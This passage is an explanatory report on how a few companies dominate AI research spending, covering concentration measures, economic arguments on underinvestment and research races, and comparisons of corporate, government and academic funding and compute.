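# Corporate Concentration of AI Research Spending: Effects on Competition and Safety

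## The terms and the economic argument

Corporate concentration of AI research spending means that a few companies pay for most of the work of creating new artificial intelligence methods and models. This research and development (R&D) spending covers staff and the computing used for experiments and training, but not the cost of serving customers once a model is on sale. The biggest spenders include the frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build models at or near the highest current capability. Critics mainly argue that concentration will end in monopoly and that the companies in charge will spend too little on safety. Both arguments rest on economic ideas that are decades older than the current industry.

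Universities did much of the early work on AI, but companies have taken the lead in roughly the last ten years. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) attributes the shift to private laboratories having data, engineering talent and compute (the computing capacity used to train, test and run models), which universities mostly lack. It presents the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry as a symbol of the shift, because half the prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry, one from academia, and the rest from collaborations and other bodies. The research organisation Epoch AI picks those models by hand, so the list is not a complete count, but selection alone seems unlikely to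 explain such a large gap.

### Three kinds of concentration, and how to measure one of them

"Concentration" in AI can mean that few firms pay for the research, that few supply its inputs, or that few make the sales. Concentration of research spending determines who chooses what to study and who holds the results. Concentration of inputs concerns chips and data centres. The extreme case is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that, according to Stanford HAI, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Competition law deals mostly with concentration of sales, because it affects the prices and terms that customers get.

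One part of the AI industry can be concentrated while another is competitive. A customer might choose among dozens of chatbots that all run on one company's chips. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes this mechanism for chips, cloud providers and distribution platforms, but does not measure how common it is. If a handful of companies did nearly all the research but some of them released open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run, hundreds of other firms could sell services built on that research.

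The standard measure regulators use for the concentration of sales is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in per cent. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Squaring makes large firms count for more than their share, so the 40 per cent firm accounts for over half of that total. A single firm with the whole market gives the maximum of 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms gives a figure near zero.

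Under *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The example market, at 3,000, is well above that threshold. A market of five equal firms is also above it, at 2,000, but a market of six equal firms is not, at 1,667. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so if the 20 and 10 per cent firms merged, it would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400. In a highly concentrated market, a rise of more than 100 is enough for the agencies to presume that a merger is illegal, and the companies then have to rebut the presumption.

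The 1,800 threshold dates from 1982. The agencies raised it in 2010 and restored it in 2023, and it survived the change of administration. In his memo *Merger Guidelines*, Ferguson (2025), as FTC chairman, told staff to keep using the 2023 guidelines. Lawyers still treated those guidelines as current in Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026.

The usefulness of an HHI depends on how the market is defined, including whether a coding assistant competes with a general chatbot and whether a free download counts as a sale. Where shares are hard to measure, the agencies may count the significant competitors instead. One can also compute an HHI for research budgets, but the 1,800 threshold would have no legal meaning there. A high HHI, even for sales, does not prove that anyone is overcharging.

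### Why companies may spend too little on research

Suppose a company could develop a better training method for $100 million. The method would earn the company $80 million, and rivals who picked it up from publications or from departing staff would gain another $70 million. Society would get $150 million of value for $100 million, so the work is worth doing. But the company would lose $20 million, so it would not do it. The $70 million is a spillover, a benefit of one firm's research that goes to others who did not pay for it.

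Richard Nelson made this argument about basic research in 1959, and Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, generalized it. Arrow starts from the premise that research produces information, which is hard to sell. A buyer cannot judge its value until he has it, and by then he has it for free. Firms also give some of the information away when they use it in a product or lose an employee. Patents prevent only some of this loss, since no patent office could trace every later discovery that drew on an earlier one and collect payment for the earlier discoverer.

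Risk further discourages private investment in research. Research results are unpredictable, and nobody will sell insurance against failure because an insured researcher would have less reason to succeed. Arrow thought the best private remedy was a large corporation with many projects, each small relative to its revenue, so that the company in effect insures itself. This argument supports some concentration, and it fits a conglomerate like Google better than a young developer that stakes most of its investors' money on its next model.

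The last of Arrow's reasons is that information costs almost nothing to share once it exists. Thomas Jefferson compared an idea to a candle flame, which can light another candle without growing dimmer, an image repeated in the National Academies' *The Role of Scientific and Technical Data and Information* (2003). For everyone to make full use of an idea, its price should be close to zero, but a price of zero pays the inventor nothing. A company can avoid this problem by keeping its results secret, but the better it does so, the fewer people use what it learned. Arrow expected the damage to be worst in basic research, which is mainly used in other people's research. Academics now make a more specific version of this complaint about closed AI laboratories.

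Arrow concluded that government or some other body outside the profit system should pay for part of the work, and Nelson had argued that universities suit basic research because they are more used to publishing. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of what he had written but no longer liked treating universities as a fix for market failure. He thought they had their own traditions and ways of advancing science, and that market failure explained little about what they did well. The economic argument therefore explains why companies would underfund open research, but it doesn't show that any particular public laboratory would do better.

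Arrow also argued that a monopolist has less incentive to invent than a competitive industry does. Suppose a monopolist earns $60 million a year and a much cheaper production method would raise that to $100 million. The monopolist would gain $40 million by inventing the method, but an outside inventor who licensed it to a competitive industry could collect the whole $100 million, because he has no existing profit to replace. Arrow proved that the outsider's incentive is larger for small improvements as well. He acknowledged that a monopolist might keep more of an invention's value, which would strengthen its incentive. By monopoly he meant a market that newcomers could not enter, and he considered a temporary lead that others can overtake to be closer to competition. Much of the dispute over AI companies is about whether the leaders have a monopoly in this sense or a temporary lead.

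### Why races can make them spend too much

Spillovers can lead companies to spend too little on research, but competition to be first can lead them to spend too much. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled firms that invest to win a reward of known size. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, describe his model as one in which only the first firm to innovate gets the reward. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published similar models in 1980.

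In a simplified version of the argument, an invention is worth $100 million both to society and to the laboratory that makes it first. Any laboratory can spend $20 million for a 50% chance of success, and if several succeed, each is equally likely to have been first.

| Laboratories trying | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected value minus everyone's costs ($ million) | Expected winnings of each laboratory, before its $20 million cost ($ million) |
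|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 75% | 35.0 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 27.5 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 13.8 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 96.9% | −3.1 | 19.4 |

Two laboratories are best for society. The second is worth funding because the first may fail. A third adds only 12.5 percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth $12.5 million to society, and costs $20 million. It joins anyway because it can expect to win $29.2 million, mostly by reducing the other laboratories' chances of winning. A fourth joins for the same reason, but a fifth stays out. The industry therefore spends $80 million, when $40 million would have been best.

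In Loury's own model, each firm chooses how much to invest, and investing more brings the expected date of success closer. The same flaw arises because no firm counts the loss it causes its rivals by speeding up, so each invests more than would be best for the group. Free entry can also bring in too many firms.

This result assumes no spillovers, so the winner's prize equals the invention's value to society. If spillovers raise that value to $400 million while the winner still collects only $100 million, the ideal number of laboratories is four, which happens to be the number the race produces. At $1 billion the ideal is five, one more than the race produces. Theory alone therefore cannot establish whether the AI industry as a whole spends too much or too little on research. It may well do both, with several companies paying for near-identical training runs while none pays for work that would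 mostly help the others.

### The two claims, link by link

The claim that concentrated corporate development leads to monopoly runs like this:

1. Building a frontier model is very expensive, and the developer pays most of the cost before it sells anything.
2. Few companies can raise that much money, so there are few frontier developers.
3. Those few stay ahead. Revenue from one model pays for the next, and challengers cannot copy the methods or get hold of the chips, cloud capacity and customers that they would need.
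4. The companies that remain gain market power, which means that they can raise prices or worsen terms without losing much business.

The first two links can hold while the third fails. Marciniak describes a loop in which compute leads to better models, better models attract customers, and customers provide the money for more compute. This loop weakens if rivals can learn the leaders' methods cheaply, so the same spillovers that discourage research also help challengers catch up. Secrecy and patents therefore matter to both sides of the argument, because they protect both the reward for doing research and the company that got there first. The word "monopoly" is also imprecise. Three or four sellers with market power would be a real problem, but that is a weaker claim than saying there would be only one seller.

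The claim about safety starts from who is in control:

1. Private companies control the leading models, and outsiders can inspect little of what goes on inside them.
2. Each company's own gains and losses therefore decide how much it spends on testing, on research into making models safe, and on holding back a model that is not ready.
3. Part of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who neither built it nor bought it. Economists call such a cost an externality. Safety research also has spillovers, since rivals can use the findings without paying.
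4. Every company gains by arriving before the others, so each moves faster, or takes less care, than all of them would choose together.
5. Spending on safety ends up too low.

Safety spending can be judged too low against at least three benchmarks: the level that would maximise the industry's joint profit, the level that would be best for buyers and sellers together, and the level that would be best for society as a whole. The same company's spending can be too low by one benchmark but not by another. Two developers who each skimp on testing to beat the other to market may both end up poorer, in which case their spending is too low even by the joint-profit benchmark. A developer whose customers are happy with its model may still be spending too little for society if the likely victims of an accident are third parties.

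The small number of companies matters little in most of this second chain. A hundred small private laboratories would also ignore harm to strangers and benefit from one another's safety research for free. The number does matter in the fourth link, where having fewer companies might help, because a company without rivals has nobody to race. It would also keep more of the benefit of its own safety research. Arrow's monopolist is slow to innovate, which is bad for anyone who wants inventions quickly but looks better to someone who thinks AI is moving too fast. A policy that broke up the leading developers could therefore ease the monopoly problem and make the safety problem worse.

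## How much private and public money pays for AI research

Nobody publishes a total for private or public spending on AI research. Partial figures exist for investment in AI companies, the largest technology companies' spending on data centres, the research costs that a few developers record, and government grants and contracts. These figures measure different things, so dividing one by another can produce an impressive ratio that means very little.

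### Money raised from investors

Investors put $285.9 billion into privately held American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of the Stanford HAI report. The world total was $344.7 billion, more than double the 2024 figure.

These are amounts raised, and a company can spend the money on advertising or leave it in the bank. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, about 80% of everything it had raised since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, an article on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. The share was that high largely because so much of the money was recent. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and another $65 billion in May, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies.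 Counting fundraising as research spending would give a figure of $95 billion for that half-year, when Anthropic's entire compute bill, for customers as well as research, was just under $9 billion.

Private investment is too low a measure in another respect. It leaves out AI research that listed companies such as Google and Meta can pay for out of their other businesses, so the $285.9 billion includes nothing that Google spends on DeepMind.

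### Money spent on data centres and chips

The largest sums are capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets. Big American technology companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. For 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts expected spending by the hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest cloud data centres, at nearly $700 billion. The Congressional Research Service expects more than $1 trillion worldwide.

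Most of this money does not pay for research. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, and those developers use part of their share to run chatbots for customers. Axios points out that some of the money pays for data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Chips also last several years, so while companies are expanding quickly, one year's purchases are much larger than the cost of the equipment they wear out that year.

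Adding capital expenditure to private investment would also count some dollars more than once. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. For example, Amazon could invest $1 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic could spend it on renting Amazon's machines to train a model, and Amazon could spend that revenue on new chips. The billion would then appear in the statistics three times, as private investment, as a research cost and as capital expenditure, although only the research cost is R&D spending.

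### Research costs in the developers' accounts

Company accounts provide the best evidence, which is fairly good for OpenAI. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the company's audited accounts and published figures from them in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times independently verified the documents. OpenAI recorded R&D costs of $7.81 billion in 2024. In 2025 they were $19.18 billion out of total costs of $34 billion, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026). The accounts list the cost of revenue separately, at $7.5 billion in 2025. OpenAI's R&D costs exceeded its revenue in both years.

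Much of that research money went directly to another large company, Microsoft. *OpenAI, adding it up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports from the same accounts that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D in 2025, or 55% of OpenAI's research costs. Most of this was presumably for cloud computing.

Epoch AI estimates from reports in The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. It attributes another $2.9 billion to staff and all other expenses, which it could not separate. Anthropic's research therefore cost at least $4.1 billion, excluding researchers' pay, and at most $7.0 billion, counting all staff and other expenses as research. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative", but they have held up reasonably well. Anthropic later reported in its prospectus a 2025 compute bill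 of $7.3 billion, compared with Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion for training and serving customers. If the missing $0.5 billion was all research, the upper limit becomes $7.5 billion.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's costs have risen so fast that figures for 2025 are already out of date. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent an estimated $5.93 billion or more on computing for training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The estimate takes the total compute bill of $8.95 billion and subtracts the cost of serving paying customers and the maximum possible cost of free access. It excludes researchers' pay but includes computing that staff use for work other than research. Anthropic's total compute bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's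 *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget. These totals include compute for customers, so research spending may not be growing at quite the same pace.

Google and Meta are the main gap in the data. Each divides its computers among its AI laboratory, its other AI products and, in Google's case, a large cloud rental business. Epoch AI is uncertain how they divide them, and estimates that DeepMind had access to compute equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025.

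### What governments spend

The United States government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI R&D in fiscal 2025, the year to September 2025, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, urged the government to double this funding every year until it reached $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Actual spending was about a fifth of the 2025 target. Meeting that target by doubling each year would have required $4 billion by fiscal 2023, so the government was more than two years behind and falling further behind.

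Stanford HAI added up individual awards and got a larger figure, $20.4 billion of federal AI spending between 2013 and 2024. This consisted of $15.9 billion in grants, $3.9 billion in contracts and about $650 million in Other Transaction Agreements, a more flexible kind of deal. More than half of the total came in the last two years. Annual spending rose from about $1.2 billion in 2020 to $5.9 billion in 2024, although growth had slowed to 20% by then. The average over the twelve years, $1.7 billion a year, is therefore less than a third of the 2024 figure.

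The two American estimates differ. Stanford HAI counted $5.05 billion in grants alone in 2024, of which the Department of Defense supplied only about 2%. That leaves $4.9 billion in non-defence grants, about 50% more than the $3.3 billion that CSIS reports for a slightly later period. Stanford HAI's figure is probably higher because it includes money that agencies pay out under an award after AI first appears in it. The Department of Health and Human Services provided 42% of the grant money in 2024, and a medical study that adopts an AI tool for reading scans could add its later funding to the total even if it contributes nothing to AI itself. The CSIS figure is probably closer to what the government spends on AI research itself.

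Defence spending on AI research is harder to measure. The Pentagon accounted for 74% of the $810 million of AI contracts and Other Transaction Agreements in 2024, or about $600 million, and its share of the grants adds another $110 million. Contracts can pay for finished software as well as research, so this $0.7 billion is not a research budget. The total may also miss a good deal of spending, because Stanford HAI used a public procurement database that would not list classified projects.

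European governments committed about $3.7 billion to AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI, including $1.6 billion from the United Kingdom, $505 million from Germany and $320 million from France. The American total for contracts is similar, at $3.9 billion. The full American total of $20.4 billion is not comparable because most of it is grants, which Stanford HAI left out for Europe because it could not get systematic data on them. The European contract total is also somewhat overstated, since many contracts are recorded at the maximum the government might pay. Government offices and other public authorities awarded about 63% of the European contract money in 2024, which suggests that much of it bought software for administration.

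In 2026, Britain launched a £500 million venture fund to back domestic AI start-ups, according to the Congressional Research Service. China has used similar state investment funds, called guidance funds, on a far larger scale. They deployed an estimated $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, according to Lynch, but across all industries, not just AI.

| Estimate | Amount | Period | What it includes | What it omits |
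|---|---|---|---|---|
| US private investment (Lynch) | $285.9 billion | 2025 | Money raised by privately held AI companies | Research that listed companies fund themselves |
| Chinese private investment (Lynch) | $12.4 billion | 2025 | The same, for China | State guidance funds |
| Capital expenditure of large US technology companies (Congressional Research Service) | About $420 billion | 2025 | AI infrastructure for all uses | Researchers' pay |
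| Capital expenditure of hyperscalers (Axios) | Nearly $700 billion | 2026, expected | The same, plus leases, power contracts and upkeep | Researchers' pay |
| OpenAI's R&D costs (ProPakistani) | $19.2 billion | 2025 | R&D as recorded in audited accounts | Cost of serving paying customers |
| Anthropic's research costs (from Epoch AI and Mint) | $4.1–7.5 billion | 2025 | Training compute; at the top, all staff and other costs too | At the bottom, researchers' pay |
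| US non-defence AI R&D (CSIS) | $3.3 billion | Fiscal 2025 | Federal research funding | Defence |
| US federal AI awards (Stanford HAI) | $20.4 billion, of which $5.9 billion in 2024 | 2013–2024 | Grants, contracts and other agreements, including defence | Probably classified work |
| European AI contracts (Stanford HAI) | $3.7 billion | 2013–2024 | Contracts, often at their maximum value | Grants |
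| Chinese guidance funds (Lynch) | $912 billion | 2000–2023 | State investment in all industries | Ordinary research grants |

### From 87 to 1 to a fairer ratio

American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, about 87 times the $3.3 billion of federal research spending. CSIS compares the same $3.3 billion with private investment of $109 billion in 2024, a ratio of 33 to 1. The 2025 ratio is higher entirely because private investment grew. Stanford HAI compares the $285.9 billion, a single year's investment, with $20.4 billion of public money over twelve years, a ratio of 14 to 1.

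The main error in the 87-to-1 ratio is that it compares money raised with money spent on research. For the ratio to be correct, American companies would have had to spend $285.9 billion on AI research in 2025, about fifteen times as much as OpenAI, one of the biggest spenders.

A better comparison uses research costs on both sides. OpenAI's $19.2 billion and Anthropic's $4.1–7.5 billion total $23.3–26.7 billion for 2025. Government figures range from CSIS's $3.3 billion to Stanford HAI's $5.9 billion for 2024, which includes defence and medical grants and some purchases that are not research. The ratio of company to government spending is therefore between about 4 to 1 (23.3 to 5.9) and about 8 to 1 (26.7 to 3.3). Adding the $0.7 billion of Pentagon awards to the CSIS figure gives $4.0 billion and a ratio of 6 or 7 to 1.

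Two companies together probably spent between four and eight times as much on AI research as the federal government did. The lower figure may be too high, because Stanford HAI's count of federal awards stops at 2024. If those awards grew by another 20% in 2025, the low end of the range would be closer to three times.

This comparison covers only two companies, so the ratio for the whole private sector must be higher. Google's research spending can only be guessed at. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, so DeepMind, with 1 million to 2.5 million, had 0.6 to 1.5 times as much. If its research costs were in the same proportion, they would be $11 billion to $28 billion, and the ratio for the three companies would be between 6 and 17 to 1. The assumption is weak, because Google designs its own chips, which may cost it less, and may split its compute differently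 between research and customers. Including Meta, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI developer) and the smaller companies would raise the ratio further, perhaps past 20. Nothing in the available accounts suggests research budgets large enough to raise it to 87.

The corrected ratio does not reflect that public money is split into much smaller amounts than private money. Stanford HAI counted 22,364 federal AI grants with a median size of $304,000. OpenAI's research costs reached that amount about every eight minutes in 2025. A grant of this size can support a small team for a while, but it cannot pay for training a frontier model. The gap is also widening. OpenAI's research costs rose by 146% between 2024 and 2025, and even in 2024 they were a third larger than all the federal awards in Stanford HAI's count.

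### Why China's ratio is hard to state

American private investment in AI was 23 times the Chinese figure in 2025. Lynch warns that this comparison probably understates the capital China directs to AI because it leaves out guidance funds, which are investment funds the state sets up to earn a return while supporting its priorities. Lynch does not say how much of the funds' $912 billion went to AI. If one tenth did, and the funds spread it evenly over 24 years, they would have invested $3.8 billion a year, about a third of China's private AI investment in 2025. If one third did, their yearly average would roughly equal that private investment. The funds are unlikely to have invested evenly, so these ratios are only rough illustrations.

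Guidance funds also differ from American research grants in that they buy stakes in companies, so they should be compared with private investment. The $3.3 billion should be compared with what the Chinese government spends on AI research in universities, state institutes and companies, but neither Lynch nor the Congressional Research Service gives that figure.

Public and private funding are also hard to separate. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of Chinese AI firms that had received both government and private venture capital, in which 71% had received the government money first. Some of the $12.4 billion may therefore have gone to companies that private investors chose because the state had already invested in them. State investment also often gives the government a say in a company's decisions.

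Company accounts give a little information about private research spending. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the stock market in January 2026 and had to publish detailed figures, which Epoch AI added to its breakdown. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff in the first six months. At those rates, the two would have spent about $760 million over the full year, even counting every employee as a researcher, which is about a twenty-fifth of OpenAI's research costs. But these figures are little help in estimating how much Alibaba or ByteDance spends.

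### Whether public money adds to private research or replaces it

When companies already spend several times as much as the government, the effect of public money on total research depends partly on how companies respond. Economists call public and private R&D complements if an extra public dollar leads companies to spend more of their own, and substitutes if it leads them to spend less. If the government adds $1 billion and companies respond by adding $200 million, total research spending rises by $1.2 billion. If companies instead cancel $600 million of planned work, the total rises by only $400 million.

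CSIS argues that public and private funding for AI research are complements. It says governments pay for early ideas and companies turn them into products, so more public research gives companies more to build on. Its evidence is mostly historical. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health were among the agencies that funded early AI work, including the first AI program in the 1950s, the first chatbot in the 1960s and rule-based systems for medical diagnosis in the 1970s. Federal money also supported machine learning, neural networks, computer vision and language processing long before they made much money. In 2024, a House of Representatives task force similarly credited decades of steady federal funding for the country's lead in AI. CSIS also appeals to the economic literature, but it does not name a study that measured the effect.

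The history is good evidence that public money came first and that companies later profited from it, but it is weaker evidence of how companies respond to changes in public funding now. Decades passed between the early work on neural networks and today's products, so a larger federal budget next year might not affect company spending for a long time. Rule-based diagnosis systems are also a weaker example than others, because they followed rules that experts wrote, and today's leading models, which learn from data, draw little on them.

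Recent totals also do not show whether public money drives private investment. Federal AI awards rose almost fivefold between 2020 and 2024, and private investment surged soon afterwards, but both may have risen because AI became more useful. Private investment worldwide more than doubled in 2025, while the latest federal figures showed growth slowing. Companies evidently did not need a matching rise in public money, at least in the short run.

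The 71% in the Chinese finding on venture capital covers only firms that received both government and private funding. The finding looks like better support because government money came first in most cases and may have served as a signal to private investors. But the sample omits firms that took state money and never attracted a private investor, including any that private investors might have backed if the state had not invested first. State funds may also have picked companies that would have found private money anyway.

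Whether public money adds to private research or replaces it probably depends a lot on what the money buys. If the government paid for its own frontier model, it would compete with companies for the same chips and engineers, and might get something a company would have produced anyway. Public money is much less likely to replace private money in areas where companies have little reason to spend. CSIS lists cybersecurity, privacy and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) as examples. These fit Arrow's argument about spillovers. The case for funding such work holds even if public money doesn't lead companies to spend more. If companies would spend nothing on a project either way, every public dollar adds a full dollar of research.

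If public and private research are complements, public research could reduce concentration in some ways and increase it in others. Published research helps challengers, as other spillovers do, but a better training method is worth most to the companies that can afford to use it on the largest scale, so public research could strengthen the companies that already lead.

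## Who has the computing power, the researchers and the leading models

Research money pays for chips and the people who know how to use them, so the gap between private and public budgets also affects, though unevenly, who has the computing power, the researchers and the leading models. Companies own most of the world's AI chips and release nearly all of the best-known models, while university researchers still write most of the published papers.

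### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of capacity in AI computing clusters rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Government and academic laboratories ran many of the leading early machines, such as the American supercomputer Summit. Public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7.

Epoch AI gets these figures from a list of individual clusters that records each one's chips, owner and power supply. Where nobody has published a chip count, it often estimates the number from the site's power capacity. The list probably misses unannounced clusters. These could be secret government machines or a company's quiet expansion, so it is hard to tell whether the private share is too high or too low. Some sites are hard to classify, such as a planned one-gigawatt campus in France that Epoch AI lists as both public and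 private. The growth rates are also approximate, because a 40% share that grew at those rates for six years would reach almost 90%.

Epoch AI also tracks chip sales, which show more clearly how few companies own most of the computing power. Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together held just over 5%.

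Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses sellers' revenue to estimate how many chips each has delivered, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It converts every chip into H100 equivalents by comparing its maximum speed on 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s. Actual speed depends on the task, so two companies with the same total may not be able to do the same amount of research.

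The method puts a significant minority of chips in a category called "Other", which covers everyone who is not a large cloud company, a leading AI developer or a Chinese customer. It does not count chips smuggled into China or computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling is unlikely to change the results much. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, about half a per cent of the 20 million H100 equivalents delivered worldwide by the end of 2025.

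### Who uses them

The companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them for research. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power, so Epoch AI's ownership figures count those chips under the cloud companies. An AI company can even rent from a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has around 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

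To measure use, Epoch AI estimated how much compute five frontier developers had for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | OpenAI's own figure for its data centre power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips, with an estimate of DeepMind's share |
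| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips, with an estimate of the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | The size of its known data centres |

The OpenAI estimate is the most convincing of the larger ones. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted to 1.74 million chips using the power that each type of Nvidia server draws (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). As a check, Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million chips.

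The Anthropic estimate depends on a rival's claim that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. That share seems high, because Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or may pay less for its chips. The DeepMind estimate involves more guesswork. Google has said that about half of its machine learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind accounts for 35% of that half, because the cloud business also sells DeepMind's models, and 57% of the other half. This gives DeepMind 46% of Google's running chips, but Epoch AI thinks the share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

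The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Their share of the world total depends on how long new chips take to start working. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The five developers therefore used about 38% of the total if installation takes three months. If it takes six, they used about 47%, or 51% before correcting for the fact that fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips would have been running. Both 38% and 47% are consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably used less than half, though 47% only narrowly. The share could reach a half if it also included the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers.

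Research alone uses a smaller part. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. If the other four did the same, frontier research used about 3 million H100 equivalents, or a fifth of the chips running worldwide. Much of the rest probably runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models and systems for other fields such as biology and robotics. Meta and Google also use a lot of computing power to choose which posts and ads people see.

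Frontier developers' share of the world's compute is likely to grow. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing at these relative rates, which would give them 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Epoch AI does not expect this to continue indefinitely, because once the leaders used most of the world's chips, they could only grow as fast as chip production. It thinks the two companies' demand is the most likely cause of a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of renting AI chips in 2026.

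### Who builds the notable models

Companies released 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, but that share depends partly on what counts as notable. Epoch AI looks for models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. These criteria probably favour companies, because beating the best existing result often takes a lot of compute and researchers tend to cite models they use, many of which are commercial products. A university's model for a narrow scientific problem could be excellent without making the list. But the citation criterion can also work against companies, since some publish little about their models.

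A constant bias would not explain why universities have fallen so far. Stanford and Tsinghua University in Beijing each contributed to 26 notable models between 2014 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI. In 2025 only one notable model came from academia alone. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) points out that there were none in 2024. Universities now appear on the list mainly as partners. Tsinghua contributed to four models in 2025, at least three of which must have been joint work.

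Industry's dominance may be spread across more than two or three companies. OpenAI (19 models), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) accounted for 44% of the 2025 list. Treating each organisation's share of the models as a market share gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 900, half the level at which American regulators call a market highly concentrated. This calculation gives minor releases the same weight as flagships, and a count of only the most capable models would almost certainly be more concentrated. The list is also concentrated by country, with 50 models from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea.

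Small developers can still produce strong models. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than SpaceXAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. The result suggests that a laboratory with modest means can sometimes make up for a lack of compute with better data, though it covers only some benchmarks and Grok 4 is no longer a leading model.

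### What academics have to work with

Most academic researchers have far less computing power than a company laboratory. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four graphics processing units (GPUs) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Most AI research runs on these chips. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a frontier-scale model of 2024, on 16,000 H100 GPUs.

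*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found a median of four GPUs per paper, using a different kind of evidence. The researchers collected 5,889 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar systems, that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The mean was 46 GPUs, because a few projects used very large numbers.

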